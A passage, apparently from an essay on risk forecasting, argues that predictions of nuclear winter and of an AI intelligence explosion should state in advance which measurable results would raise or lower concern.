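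Stating what would change the claim is the least common of these practices and the easiest. TTAPS could have specified how little fuel in city centres, or how much early rain, would reduce the cooling it predicted to a few degrees. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion could say what they would conclude if measured values of *r* fell below 1, or if no superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2027 even though companies had not slowed down.

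Such a statement has to name the test and say which results would raise or lower concern. When METR's figures implied faster progress than the AI 2027 team's August model had expected, the team blamed the model and became more alarmed. That may have been the right response, but readers could not have known in advance which results would make the team less worried. Nobody can name a safe test for extinction, so the statement has to cover the steps on the way, such as whether an AI system can run a biological laboratory without human help.
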